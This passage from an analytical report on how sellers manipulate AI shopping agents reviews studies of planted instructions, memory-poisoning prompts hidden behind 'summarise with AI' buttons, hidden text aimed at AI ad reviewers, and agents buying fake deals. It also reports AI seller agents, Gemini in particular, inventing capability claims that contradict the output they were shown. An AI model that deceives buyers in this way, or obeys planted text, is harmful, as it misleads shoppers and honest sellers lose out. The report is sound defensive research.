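The rewriting models in both studies had instructions to stay truthful. Other researchers have tested what happens when sellers lie.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. It compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation: invented credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and two planted instructions, one more forceful than the other.

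Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the stronger planted instruction had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulator when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or on the small open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Agents running on the two small models also paid more to businesses that invented credentials or popularity.

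This gap suggests that better models can learn to give less weight to aggressive sales talk. But the simulation made that fairly easy, because a customer's satisfaction depended only on getting the right items and amenities at a low price. An agent could safely ignore a restaurant's awards, whether or not they were real. None of the manipulators lied about something the customer had asked for, such as parking, where an agent can't simply ignore the claim.

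Even agents that resisted manipulation could shop poorly. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model, always took the first offer in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this bias made response speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. A seller could exploit the bias by replying faster, without lying.

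A year later, many agents still bought fake deals. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, tested nine models in a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, though Claude Opus never did. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

Opus's result shows that a model can learn to avoid this kind of trap. If the runs were split equally among the models, Opus had 684, and zero failures in that many independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. That limit applies only to deals as blatant as the one in the test, so the result is weaker evidence about fakes that are harder to spot. The overall failure rate of 37% is far above the rates of under 1% that some recent models achieve on standard tests of planted instructions.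 The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but the gap would make sense if providers had worked more on making models resist planted instructions than on making them spot fake bargains.

Chatbots that people already use have similar trouble with dishonest shops. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the firm Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, including knock-off sellers and imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Scam sites were most likely to displace smaller brands, perhaps because there is less genuine information about those brands online.

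In one case from F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater Cold Scam*, a tester asked ChatGPT about a sweater from a suspicious advertisement and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the sweater and repeated the shop's claims that it was reduced from $199 to $59.99 in a retirement sale and that only six were left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card, but it did not tell the tester to avoid the shop.

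In ACES, labels saying that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product. But even an agent that isn't swayed by these labels can do harm if it repeats a misleading one to a shopper who believes it.

### Accurate prices that are hard to compare

A seller can also mislead an agent with a price list that is complete and correct. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied this in a simulated market with two sellers of a subscription service. The total price of a subscription is

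setup fee + months × (base charge + markup + excess-use charge − credit).

The excess-use charge applied only above a free allowance, and the credit went only to customers who used the service enough. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and one of three descriptions of the fees, all of which gave the same total. The first stated the rules directly, the second put them in a different order, and the third used annual and bulk figures that the buyer had to convert.

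Ning compared four versions of a buyer that used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Two simply read the contracts, one with a short limit on its reasoning and one with a longer one. The third wrote out the sums for a calculator, and a fixed rule then chose the better offer. The fourth received the correct totals but made the final choice itself.

| Version of the buyer | Chose the best option | Average gain on a fixed set of offers | Lowest gain at equilibrium |
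|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 33% | −2.4 | −31.0 |
| Longer reasoning | 58% | 15.3 | −1.1 |
| Calculator | 84% | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| Correct totals supplied | 69% | 26.9 | 53.1 |

A buyer's gain is the value of the service minus its price, in the simulation's currency. The last column also subtracts a small charge for computing. A negative gain means the buyer would have done better to buy nothing.

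The third column weights every combination of the sellers' choices equally, as an ordinary test would, and the calculator does best. The last column accounts for the sellers' incentives by giving the buyer's worst result across correlated equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which neither seller would gain by departing from its part. On this measure, the version with correct totals does best, even though it makes more mistakes.

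The ranking changes because mistakes made with the calculator are more useful to the sellers. In one case, two services were worth 288 and 348 to the buyer, and their true totals were 166.8 and 288, so the first offer was better by about 61 units. The model left out some of the fees and arrived at totals of 129 and 162. The calculator did the sums correctly, but the missing fees made the second offer appear better by 27 units, and the buyer took it. Against a rival with a markup of 4 and reordered rules, a seller does best by doing the same, which earns it 28.2 units on average, compared with 17.7 if it states the rules directly. When the buyer has the correct totals, the most profitable reply to the same rival is a plain description with no markup.

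The reversal is uncertain. The version with correct totals leads by 20 units, but when Ning repeatedly resampled the 48 scenarios and recalculated the equilibria, the difference ranged from −13 to 34. The result also comes from one small model, which produced sums or answers in an invalid form in about 14% of its attempts with the calculator. A leading model would probably make far fewer mistakes. Still, the study shows how a score on a fixed set of offers can mislead, as adaptive attacks show for scores on a fixed set of planted instructions.

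Better models could end this form of manipulation. Ning proves that if a buyer always calculates the true price and picks the better offer, and if complicated descriptions cost sellers even slightly more to produce, no seller uses them at equilibrium. But the agent also has to look up the details. In an experiment with eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). Reading pages also takes real agents time and computing power, so a provider that limits reading to save them gives sellers a reason to keep unwelcome details off the first page.

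### What a filter can see

A filter that reads only the listing can look for signs of dishonesty, such as pressure to buy at once, attacks on competitors or contradictory specifications. Bagga and colleagues tried one that needs very little extra compute. They used a single prompt to ask the model to rank the products and to list any whose descriptions looked misleading or manipulative.

Bagga and colleagues then attacked the system with fourteen fixed methods and with a version of their automated search that looked for stealthy manipulation. With the extra request in place, overt manipulation counted against a listing, and the search tended to move towards non-manipulative prose. They conclude that, at least in their setting, the remaining gains in rank came from genuinely better descriptions.

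This is encouraging because it suggests that a seller who tries to rank well without looking manipulative to the model may end up writing an ordinary, informative description. But from the description alone, a model can judge only whether it looks honest. The seller of a noisy machine can write "Runs at 35 decibels" just as easily as the seller of a quiet one. The sweater shop's figures were also consistent, since $59.99 is 70% less than $199, but the listing gave no proof that anyone had ever paid $199.

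To catch such claims, the agent could compare the noise level with the manufacturer's specification, look up the sweater's price at other shops, or check how long the shop has existed. These checks take time, so a provider might run them only on listings that a faster filter has flagged. How well that works depends on how many of the flagged listings are dishonest.

### Why most alarms can be false

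Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 listings and 1% of them are manipulative. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones sounds good.

The filter flags 950 of the 1,000 manipulative listings and 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 honest ones. About two-thirds of the 2,930 flagged listings are therefore honest. Because honest listings are so much more common, even a 2% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

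The same filter looks better or worse depending on how common manipulation is.

| Share of listings that are manipulative | Manipulative listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

If 1% of listings are manipulative and the provider wants nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the filter can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest listings, nearly 20 times fewer than before. A filter that deters manipulation also makes its own alarms less reliable, because a smaller share of the remaining listings is manipulative.

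How serious this is depends on what happens to a flagged listing. If the agent skips it, the user hardly notices, because about 98% of honest listings remain. The share of manipulative listings also falls, from 1% to 0.05%. Most of the harm falls on honest sellers. If each seller updated its page monthly, the filter checked every new version, and its errors were independent, about one in five honest sellers would face at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the same sellers might be flagged repeatedly because of how they write or what they sell.

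Checking flagged listings properly before acting on them protects these sellers and can also be worth the money. At the costs in the inspection game, inspecting pays for itself if more than 5% of the inspected listings are manipulative. If 1% of all listings are manipulative, inspecting at random loses money, but 32% of the flagged listings are manipulative, so inspecting those is well worth the cost. The provider would find 950 manipulations by inspecting all 2,930 flagged listings, compared with about 29 by inspecting the same number at random.

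This changes the rest point of the game. If the filter costs almost nothing to run and a proper inspection is always accurate, inspecting flagged listings is worthwhile as long as at least 5% of the alarms are correct. Alarms reach that threshold when about 0.11% of sellers manipulate, compared with 5% in the original game. A mediocre filter followed by a good inspection can therefore greatly reduce manipulation, provided the filter keeps catching 95% of it.

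### When sellers write to avoid the filter

Dishonest sellers have a strong reason to rewrite their listings until the filter lets them through, while honest sellers may not know it exists. The filter then catches fewer dishonest sellers but wrongly flags as many honest ones as before.

If careful rewriting reduces the share of manipulative listings that the filter catches from 95% to 10%, and everything else stays as in the first example, the filter flags 100 manipulative listings and 1,980 honest ones. Fewer than 5% of the flagged listings are then manipulative, so inspecting them is no longer worthwhile.

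Deterrence also fails. With the payoffs in the inspection game, sellers stay honest only if they have at least a 20% chance of getting caught. If the provider inspects only flagged listings, and the filter flags 10% of manipulations, that chance can't exceed 10% even if the provider inspects every flagged listing. A manipulation would then earn an average of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $40 = $5. More sellers would manipulate, and inspection would start to pay again, but it would no longer deter them.

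Whether sellers could get that far depends on what the filter looks for. The stealth test by Bagga and colleagues is some evidence that sellers couldn't easily do it with a manipulative style. But it used only one search method against one simple request, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed how badly defences can do when attackers try harder to beat them. A false number is easier to hide than a manipulative style, because the seller can copy the wording of an honest listing and change only the figure.

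Checks against outside sources are harder to evade. Rewriting a description won't change the manufacturer's specification or the age of a shop's website. The seller can respond by faking other sources, such as by posting reviews that confirm the false noise level, but each source the agent consults adds to the cost. The defence weakens if the seller can fake all the sources for the same small sum, or if the product is so obscure that the seller has written everything about it. Shops selling unbranded goods might therefore be harder to police than those selling well-known models.

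A provider can also have the agent verify one randomly chosen claim from each listing, so that the seller doesn't know which claims are safe to falsify. If one of five claims is false, the agent has a 20% chance of checking it, which is just enough to deter the seller in the inspection game if the check always works. If three are false, the chance of checking a false one rises to 60%. Sellers would then do best to tell only the lie that most influences the agent, and the provider would do better to check the important claims more often.

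### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A filter needs a definition of what it should catch. Testing only for truth would miss accurate but misleading claims, such as the dehumidifier's "up to 12 litres a day". Intent to influence the shopping agent doesn't work as a test either, because the AI seller in ACES shares it with an honest shopkeeper who moves the most useful feature to the top of the page.

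Defining manipulation by its effect on the user explains why it matters, but the definition is hard to apply to a single listing. In ACES, a new description raised one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by almost 22 percentage points without inventing any features, at least going by the instructions. The change helped buyers if the old description had hidden a good product, but harmed them if the new one drew the agent away from a better mousepad. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it has no measure of which mousepad was best. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that shopping often has no single right answer.

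Testing the agent is more practical than judging the seller. Ning's three descriptions of the same contract contain the same facts, so an ideal buyer would choose the same offer whichever description it read. A provider could test real listings by putting the facts into a standard format and checking whether the agent's choice changes. If it does, the wording changed the choice. The provider could then have the agent decide from the standard version, without accusing anyone of manipulation.

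Someone still has to choose which facts go into the standard version. If the field is just "litres per day", the misleading figure will still appear. A field for "litres per day at 20°C and 60% humidity" would exclude it unless the seller lied, but the marketplace has to know enough about dehumidifiers to ask for that. A standard format also loses some useful details from honest descriptions, such as a note that the water tank is awkward to empty. It doesn't change ratings either, and these had a larger effect in ACES than a modest price cut.

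The lack of a clear line also makes it harder to train models. OpenAI's automated attacker learns because a program can check whether a planted instruction worked, but to check whether a slightly slanted description led an agent to the wrong dehumidifier, the program would need data on which one was right for that user. Simulated markets such as Ning's and Magentic Marketplace supply this data by assigning each product a known value to the buyer. A provider could train its agent there, with AI sellers that change their descriptions as the agent improves, and reward the agent for the value of what it buys. The agent would still need practice with claims it can't verify, to learn when to look for a second source and when to tell the user that a claim is unconfirmed.

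## Why ordinary sellers join in, and what follows for the market

Researchers, or AI models they used, played the sellers in the tests so far. Real businesses have also begun to steer AI assistants, and in 2026 several security teams searched for businesses doing this.

### What investigators found on live sites

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to put a promotional message into an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, which placed them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. A reader who clicked got the summary, but the prompt also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the reader asked for product advice weeks later, the answer might favour that company, and the reader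 would have no reason to suspect the button.

All 31 were real businesses, not scammers, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the method to free, ready-made tools that their makers advertise as a way to gain visibility in language models. A marketing employee could install one without thinking of it as an attack. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant's later advice changed. Some behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred, so the company's repairs seem to have had some effect.

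Planted instructions were rare on ordinary web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, the study confirmed 12,075 instructions on 285 of the archive's 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Two more search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts.

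| Purpose (some instructions have several) | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote content or products | 1,040 | 35 |
| Make an AI system cite the page | 542 | 2 |
| Make an AI system write positive reviews | 502 | 85 |

Most people who wrote these instructions seem to have wanted to keep AI systems away from their pages or to spoil the copies those systems made. Only about 7% of the instructions promoted content or products. Those came from 35 hosts, although one host can carry listings from many sellers.

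The instructions rarely worked, either. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The highest rate of compliance was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, models followed the instructions 0.2% to 1.1% of the time.

These low numbers are weak evidence of how common persuasive manipulation is, because it doesn't require any of the phrases in the search. The archive also predates the consumer shopping agents of 2026.

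A similar scan that Google published in April 2026 found businesses planting text to promote themselves, including one elaborate example apparently written by an automated search-optimization tool. Detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and destruction rather than self-promotion, so the rise doesn't show that more sellers were joining in. The security firm Forcepoint reported live examples in the same week that Google published its scan, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

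Criminals also tried to manipulate AI systems. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Another site was designed to get assistants to recommend a phishing page that imitated a betting platform. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in real use. Fake shops can also be recommended without hidden text. Landymore reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending sites that cloned those of defunct brands to steal bank details.

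An established shop's reasons for manipulating AI shopping agents need more explanation than a criminal's, because the shop has customers and a reputation to lose.

### Why an honest shop would exaggerate

Suppose two shops sell similar dehumidifiers through the same agent. If both describe their machines honestly, each earns $50 a day. If only one exaggerates, it earns $65 and its honest rival earns $30. If both exaggerate, each earns $45. The table shows one shop's daily earnings.

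| | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Shop is honest | $50 | $30 |
| Shop exaggerates | $65 | $45 |

Each shop earns an extra $15 by exaggerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore exaggerate, and each ends up $5 worse off than if both had stayed honest. Their combined earnings might fall because disappointed buyers return their machines or stop using the agent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its equilibrium is strict, unlike the mixed one in the inspection game, so the shops go back to exaggerating after any small disturbance.

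A penalty deters exaggeration once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds $15. The platform has to catch more than 15% of exaggerations if a caught shop loses $100, but only just over 1.5% if it loses $1,000. A seller that can reopen under a new name and loses only $10 will exaggerate even if the platform always catches it. Much exaggeration breaks no rule, so its expected penalty is zero.

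Uneven penalties can leave honest shops worse off. If the penalty restrains an established shop but not a disposable rival with no reputation, sales move to the rival, which earns $65 while the established shop earns $30.

The two shops could also restrain each other, because they compete every day. Suppose each stays honest until the other exaggerates, and then exaggerates for ever. Let d be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. A shop that breaks the truce earns $65 once and $45 a day after that, so honesty pays if

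50/(1 − d) ≥ 65 + 45d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.75. Any shop that expects to be in business next month meets this condition easily. But the truce depends on each shop spotting the other's exaggeration quickly. In a marketplace with thousands of sellers, nobody can watch everyone, and a newcomer has never agreed to hold back.

Defences also affect how much sellers gain by exaggerating. If the agent gave less weight to sales talk, so that exaggerating earned only $2 extra, a $100 penalty would deter it at a detection rate of just over 2%.

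### What happens when AI agents write the listings

A seller can now have an AI agent write its product descriptions. The model then determines how much they exaggerate, and the seller may never read them. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave in this position.

The products in their market were real data tools, programs that fetch facts from a website, such as an Amazon product's price or an Instagram account's follower count. They took ten popular tools for each platform from an online store. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on 30 Amazon products or Instagram accounts and recorded which of 12 facts it returned for each, which gave them 360 questions per platform. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, while four of the ten answered none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

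The buyers were Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each question, the buyer received ten short descriptions in random order and chose a tool. It had no names, prices or reviews, so it could base its choice only on the sellers' wording.

Each tool had its own seller agent. In every round, the seller received the tool's original description, a sample of its real output, all the current descriptions and how many times buyers had chosen each tool. Tang and colleagues gave the seller a one-sentence instruction that its objective was to be selected more often in the next round and that it could rewrite or keep its description. The instruction didn't mention honesty or rivals. They ran the market for 19 rounds of rewriting with each of five seller models.

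All five models rewrote the descriptions most of the time and made more and more claims. The original Amazon descriptions contained an average of 0.4 facts that the tool did not return for most products. In the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A false claim can be an honest mistake, so the researchers also counted claims that contradicted the sample output the seller had seen. By the final round, Gemini's Amazon descriptions contained 4.7 such claims on average, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. The five models had the same information and the same incentive, so the difference comes from the models and the software that runs them.

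Exaggeration changed which tools won. The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool, averaged over the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

The averages can hide large differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the Amazon descriptions, the best tool got 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

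Under the first four models, mild exaggeration reduced the best tool's sales in most cases, but the lost sales went to other capable tools, so buyers were hardly affected. Buyers' success rate rose in 11 of the 16 markets and never ended more than seven points below its starting level. The longer lists of facts helped buyers tell the capable tools apart.

Under Gemini, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike. In one Amazon round, six descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time. Tools that could answer almost nothing had never been chosen before, but they ended up with between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices.

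Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and that the buyer cannot check. If every seller gains from the same claim, every seller makes it, and buyers can no longer learn anything from it. Sellers of good products then earn nothing extra for their quality, as in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell sound used cars from bad ones.

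Listings for ordinary products give a shopping agent more information than the descriptions in this market did, including prices, ratings and brand names. Sellers can distort some of this too, but if they all advertised the same price and then charged more, someone would notice. The collapse on Amazon is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

All ten sellers in each market used the same model, though. In a real market, a seller of a weak product could choose whichever model exaggerates most. Such a seller would have a reason to do so, since weak tools won between 12% and 27% of all choices over a full run when sellers used Gemini, and almost none when they used the other models. The restraint of the other four models may therefore protect buyers less than the results suggest.

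In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only facts their tool returned made Gemini's exaggeration mild. Telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made Gemini's exaggeration worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's exaggeration stayed mild in both cases. However, vendors write their own agents' instructions, and a vendor that profits from inflated claims may leave out that sentence about facts. Model providers could instead train their models not to exaggerate, so that restraint doesn't depend on the vendor.

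A marketplace can also check the claims. In the experiment, unsupported claims rose above the highest level seen under the milder models within three rewrites, and did so by the round in which buyers' success first fell. A store that runs such tools for its customers already has a record of what each one returns. Tang and colleagues suggest showing this record beside the description. For a dehumidifier, the nearest equivalent would be measured noise levels or return rates.

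### Why a platform may weaken its own penalties

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, explain why a platform might rationally choose a weak penalty for exaggeration, even if exaggerating is profitable for sellers.

The platform is an AI search service that reads several pages, writes an answer and cites some of its sources. A citation makes a seller more visible. In each round, the seller sees the platform's latest defence and rewrites its pages. The platform compares the pages before and after the rewrite, guesses what the seller is doing and adjusts its defence.

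Each page has a quality, q, and a degree of manipulation, m, which measures features that chase citations without informing the reader. The page's score is

score = βq − αm + noise,

where β is the weight the platform gives to quality and α is the strength of its penalty. A higher score means a better chance of being cited.

The platform cannot observe quality directly, and this is a problem if good pages also tend to look manipulative. Suppose the maker of the quietest dehumidifier also employs the best copywriter. A penalty on polished, confident prose would then demote the best machine. With several constants combined, the platform's best penalty is

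α = (B − kρ)/c, or zero if that is negative.

Here ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, B measures how well a small penalty cuts the visibility of rewritten pages, k measures the harm from demoting good pages, and c reflects the cost of a stronger defence. If B is 2, k is 4 and c is 1, the best penalty is 2 when quality and manipulation are uncorrelated. It falls to 1 at a correlation of 0.25 and to zero at 0.5, above which the platform still does best to tolerate manipulation.

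Even a strong penalty can lose its effect. In the model, the visibility it removes depends on the product of the penalty's strength, the size of the manipulation and the accuracy of the platform's guess about the seller's methods. If all three fall by half, the penalty removes only an eighth as much visibility.

The contest can then reach a rest point where neither side gains much from another move and users have gained nothing overall. The seller has already made the improvements that are worth their cost, the platform barely penalises manipulation, and the small benefits of tidier formatting cancel out the harm from invented claims.

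In a five-round simulation using shopping queries, an automated GEO system rewrote pages while the platform warned its model about suspicious text. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the quality of the rewrites and the usefulness of the answers fell below their levels without manipulation.

The simulation is better evidence than the theory for why sellers manipulate. In the score formula, manipulation can only lower a page's score, so the formula doesn't explain what a seller gains from manipulating. It is more useful for explaining why the platform is reluctant to punish manipulation.

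### Rewarding facts the platform can check

With only a penalty, sellers know what to avoid but have nothing profitable to do instead, so Xu and colleagues add a reward. For each fact that a rewritten page makes more prominent and the original page supports, the platform subtracts a credit from the page's suspicion score, up to a limit. It then moves less suspicious pages towards the front of the material its model reads.

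Suppose a rewritten dehumidifier page has a suspicion score of 0.6, and each checkable fact lowers the score by 0.1. If the rewrite makes the tank size, weight and power use easier to find, the score falls to 0.3. A phrase such as "industry-leading" doesn't lower the score and may raise it.

The researchers compared this scheme with three common defences on three sets of queries, each with three answering models. The table gives the results for shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percentage points.

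| Defence | Rewritten pages' visibility removed | Change in visibility compared with no rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model about suspicious pages | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Delete typical GEO phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward checkable facts | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Removing pages cuts manipulation most, but sellers also lose half the visibility they had before they rewrote anything. The reward scheme had the highest total in all nine combinations of queries and models, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points.

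Both parts of that total depend on the same final visibility, so it can be large only if rewriting raised a page's visibility before the defence acted. The figures in the table imply a rise of about 19% under the reward scheme and no more than 1% under the other defences. The scheme's lead therefore depends partly on rewrites that gained more initially. This is welcome if they gained by offering better information, and an AI judge's ratings modestly support this explanation. Rewritten pages averaged 0.760 under the scheme and 0.741 under the best alternative, while the answers averaged 0.520 and 0.515 respectively.

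The scheme needs both the reward and the penalty. Without the penalty, the total turned negative, because sellers could earn credit for a few facts while manipulating freely. Without the reward, sellers stayed close to the stalled outcome. The gain shrank when sellers were told the rule, but the scheme still did far better than a warning alone.

The theory behind the scheme covers only small rewards and small changes near a rest point, so it doesn't rule out that a seller could do better with a very different strategy.

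The scheme also needs each page's text before and after editing. A new page has no earlier version, so it can't earn credit to offset any suspicion its seller might face. Shops that add many new products would often have this problem.

A more basic problem is that the scheme checks facts against the seller's own original page. A seller who falsely claimed 35 decibels from the start could earn credit for making the claim more prominent, while an honest seller who adds a missing noise level would earn none because the figure isn't on the original page. The researchers chose this rule because many fabrications escaped detection when they let the platform verify claims against an outside page that the manipulator had created. A trusted outside source, such as a testing laboratory, could solve both problems, but the experiments didn't include one.

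### Whether the rewriting settles down

Sellers can pull rankings away from quality without lying. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rank pages on six subjects, including retail, for 20 rounds. After each round, they identified the features that distinguished the top tenth of pages. A second model then rewrote some of the losing pages to have more of those features, with instructions not to change the facts. A third model judged quality.

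In all six subjects, resembling a winning page became a weaker sign of quality. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell by an average of 0.068, and in retail it fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Rewriting pages toward random features instead barely changed the correlation in two of the three subjects tested and lowered it less in the third. Copying the winners therefore seems to have caused most of the decline.

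Quality did not fall steadily, and in retail it rose, but the ranking became a weaker indicator of it. This could help a platform that wants to penalise the winning style. Once everyone has copied that style, the penalty demotes fewer good pages, which justifies a stronger penalty under Xu and colleagues' formula. The benefit would be small, because the correlations were weak from the start.

The ranking model in that experiment never changed, and each seller ignored what the others might do next. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies publishers that respond to one another. Each publisher wants an AI search service to cite it but also wants to stay close to its original text. At every step, one publisher makes any change that improves its position. Whether this process ends depends on how the service divides its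 citations among them.

If the closest match to the answer gets all the credit, publishers rarely settle on fixed texts. One edits its text to match slightly better than its rival's, and the rival does the same. Eventually one decides the next change is not worth making and returns to its original text. The other can then undo some of its own changes, which gives the first a reason to start again. In some of these games, there is no pair of texts at which both publishers would stop.

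Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers always stop revising their texts eventually if credit rises linearly with relevance and the service uses every publisher's text. Under these conditions, every revision that benefits a publisher also raises a single quantity, called a potential. The potential has an upper limit, so publishers eventually run out of revisions worth making. The proof fails if the service uses only some of the texts, because a small edit can then move a publisher into or out of the selection.

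A third rule, softmax, gives every publisher some credit, with the largest share going to the best match. Play is not guaranteed to settle under softmax, but in simulations with five publishers it did so every time the service used all five texts. Under both softmax and the straight-line rule, play settled less often when the service used fewer texts.

A shopping agent usually reads a few pages and buys one product. This is closest to the arrangement in which sellers' strategies rarely settle, so sellers may keep rewriting their pages indefinitely even if no new attack or defence appears. An agent that spread similar purchases across several good sellers might make the competition more stable, but some buyers would get their second-best option.

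Constant rewriting can help users. In most of the simulations, giving all the credit to the best match produced more relevant answers and citations than rules that led to less rewriting, because publishers worked harder to match what users wanted. This advantage may not carry over to shopping, because the simulations don't include false claims, whereas a seller can move its text closer to "a quiet dehumidifier" without making the machine any quieter.

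### When the marketplace profits too

Xu and colleagues assume that the platform wants good answers, but a marketplace that sells advertising has mixed motives. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what such a marketplace might learn to do.

The simulation has six sellers of differing quality, a marketplace and a shopping agent. The marketplace decides how much its ranking depends on quality and on sellers' payments. It also awards badges and can place decoys, which are unattractive products that make another look better. Sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. The agent follows a formula whose biases, including a preference for the top of the list, come from ACES and other studies of real models. The marketplace and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The table shows the effect on buyers' surplus,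 which is the quality of what they get minus its price.

| Who learns | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The sellers' optimisation helped buyers when the marketplace ranked by quality. Better sellers had higher profit margins and could afford to optimise their descriptions more, so optimised descriptions tended to belong to better products. But once the marketplace learned to sell its top positions, a low-quality seller could buy a place where the agent was likely to notice its description. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

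If the two effects had simply added up, buyers would have lost 17.4%. They lost more than twice that, because each side's strategy made the other's more profitable. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is "vertical" because the marketplace and the sellers are at different levels of the supply chain, and "tacit" because they never make an agreement. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of coordination, which would not exist here.

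Whether the sellers' optimisation helped or harmed buyers depended on how the marketplace ranked products. As long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, optimisation raised buyers' surplus by between 7% and 9%. When only payments counted, it cut buyers' surplus by 69%. The benefit depends on the generous assumption that the marketplace knows each product's true quality. In Tang and colleagues' market, where products were listed in random order and buyers had only the sellers' claims to go on, exaggeration helped the weak data tools.

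The sharp threshold may also be an artifact of the simulation, which uses a formula for the agent instead of a working model. The agent's bias toward certain positions was enough alone to cause 29.4 points of the 37.1% loss, and the harm disappeared when the agent had no biases. Those biases came from studies of models from 2025 or earlier, so the loss would be smaller if position influences newer agents less.

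A model provider can reduce this bias without the marketplace's help. Gao and colleagues showed their ranking model each set of pages five times in different orders and averaged the results, and a shopping agent could do the same with a list of products. This takes more computing for each purchase, but it gives sellers less reason to pay for a top position. But it works only for products that the marketplace includes in the list, and a seller may be able to pay to be included too.

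## Limits on what a deceived agent can do

Training and filters make manipulation less likely to succeed, and a provider can also reduce the user's loss when it does. In the earlier example, with a benefit of $6 and a loss of $80, delegating was worthwhile only if manipulation succeeded in less than 7.5% of purchases. If spending caps and returns cut the loss to $20, the limit rises to 6/20, or 30%, so the service can still be worth using even if manipulation succeeds fairly often.

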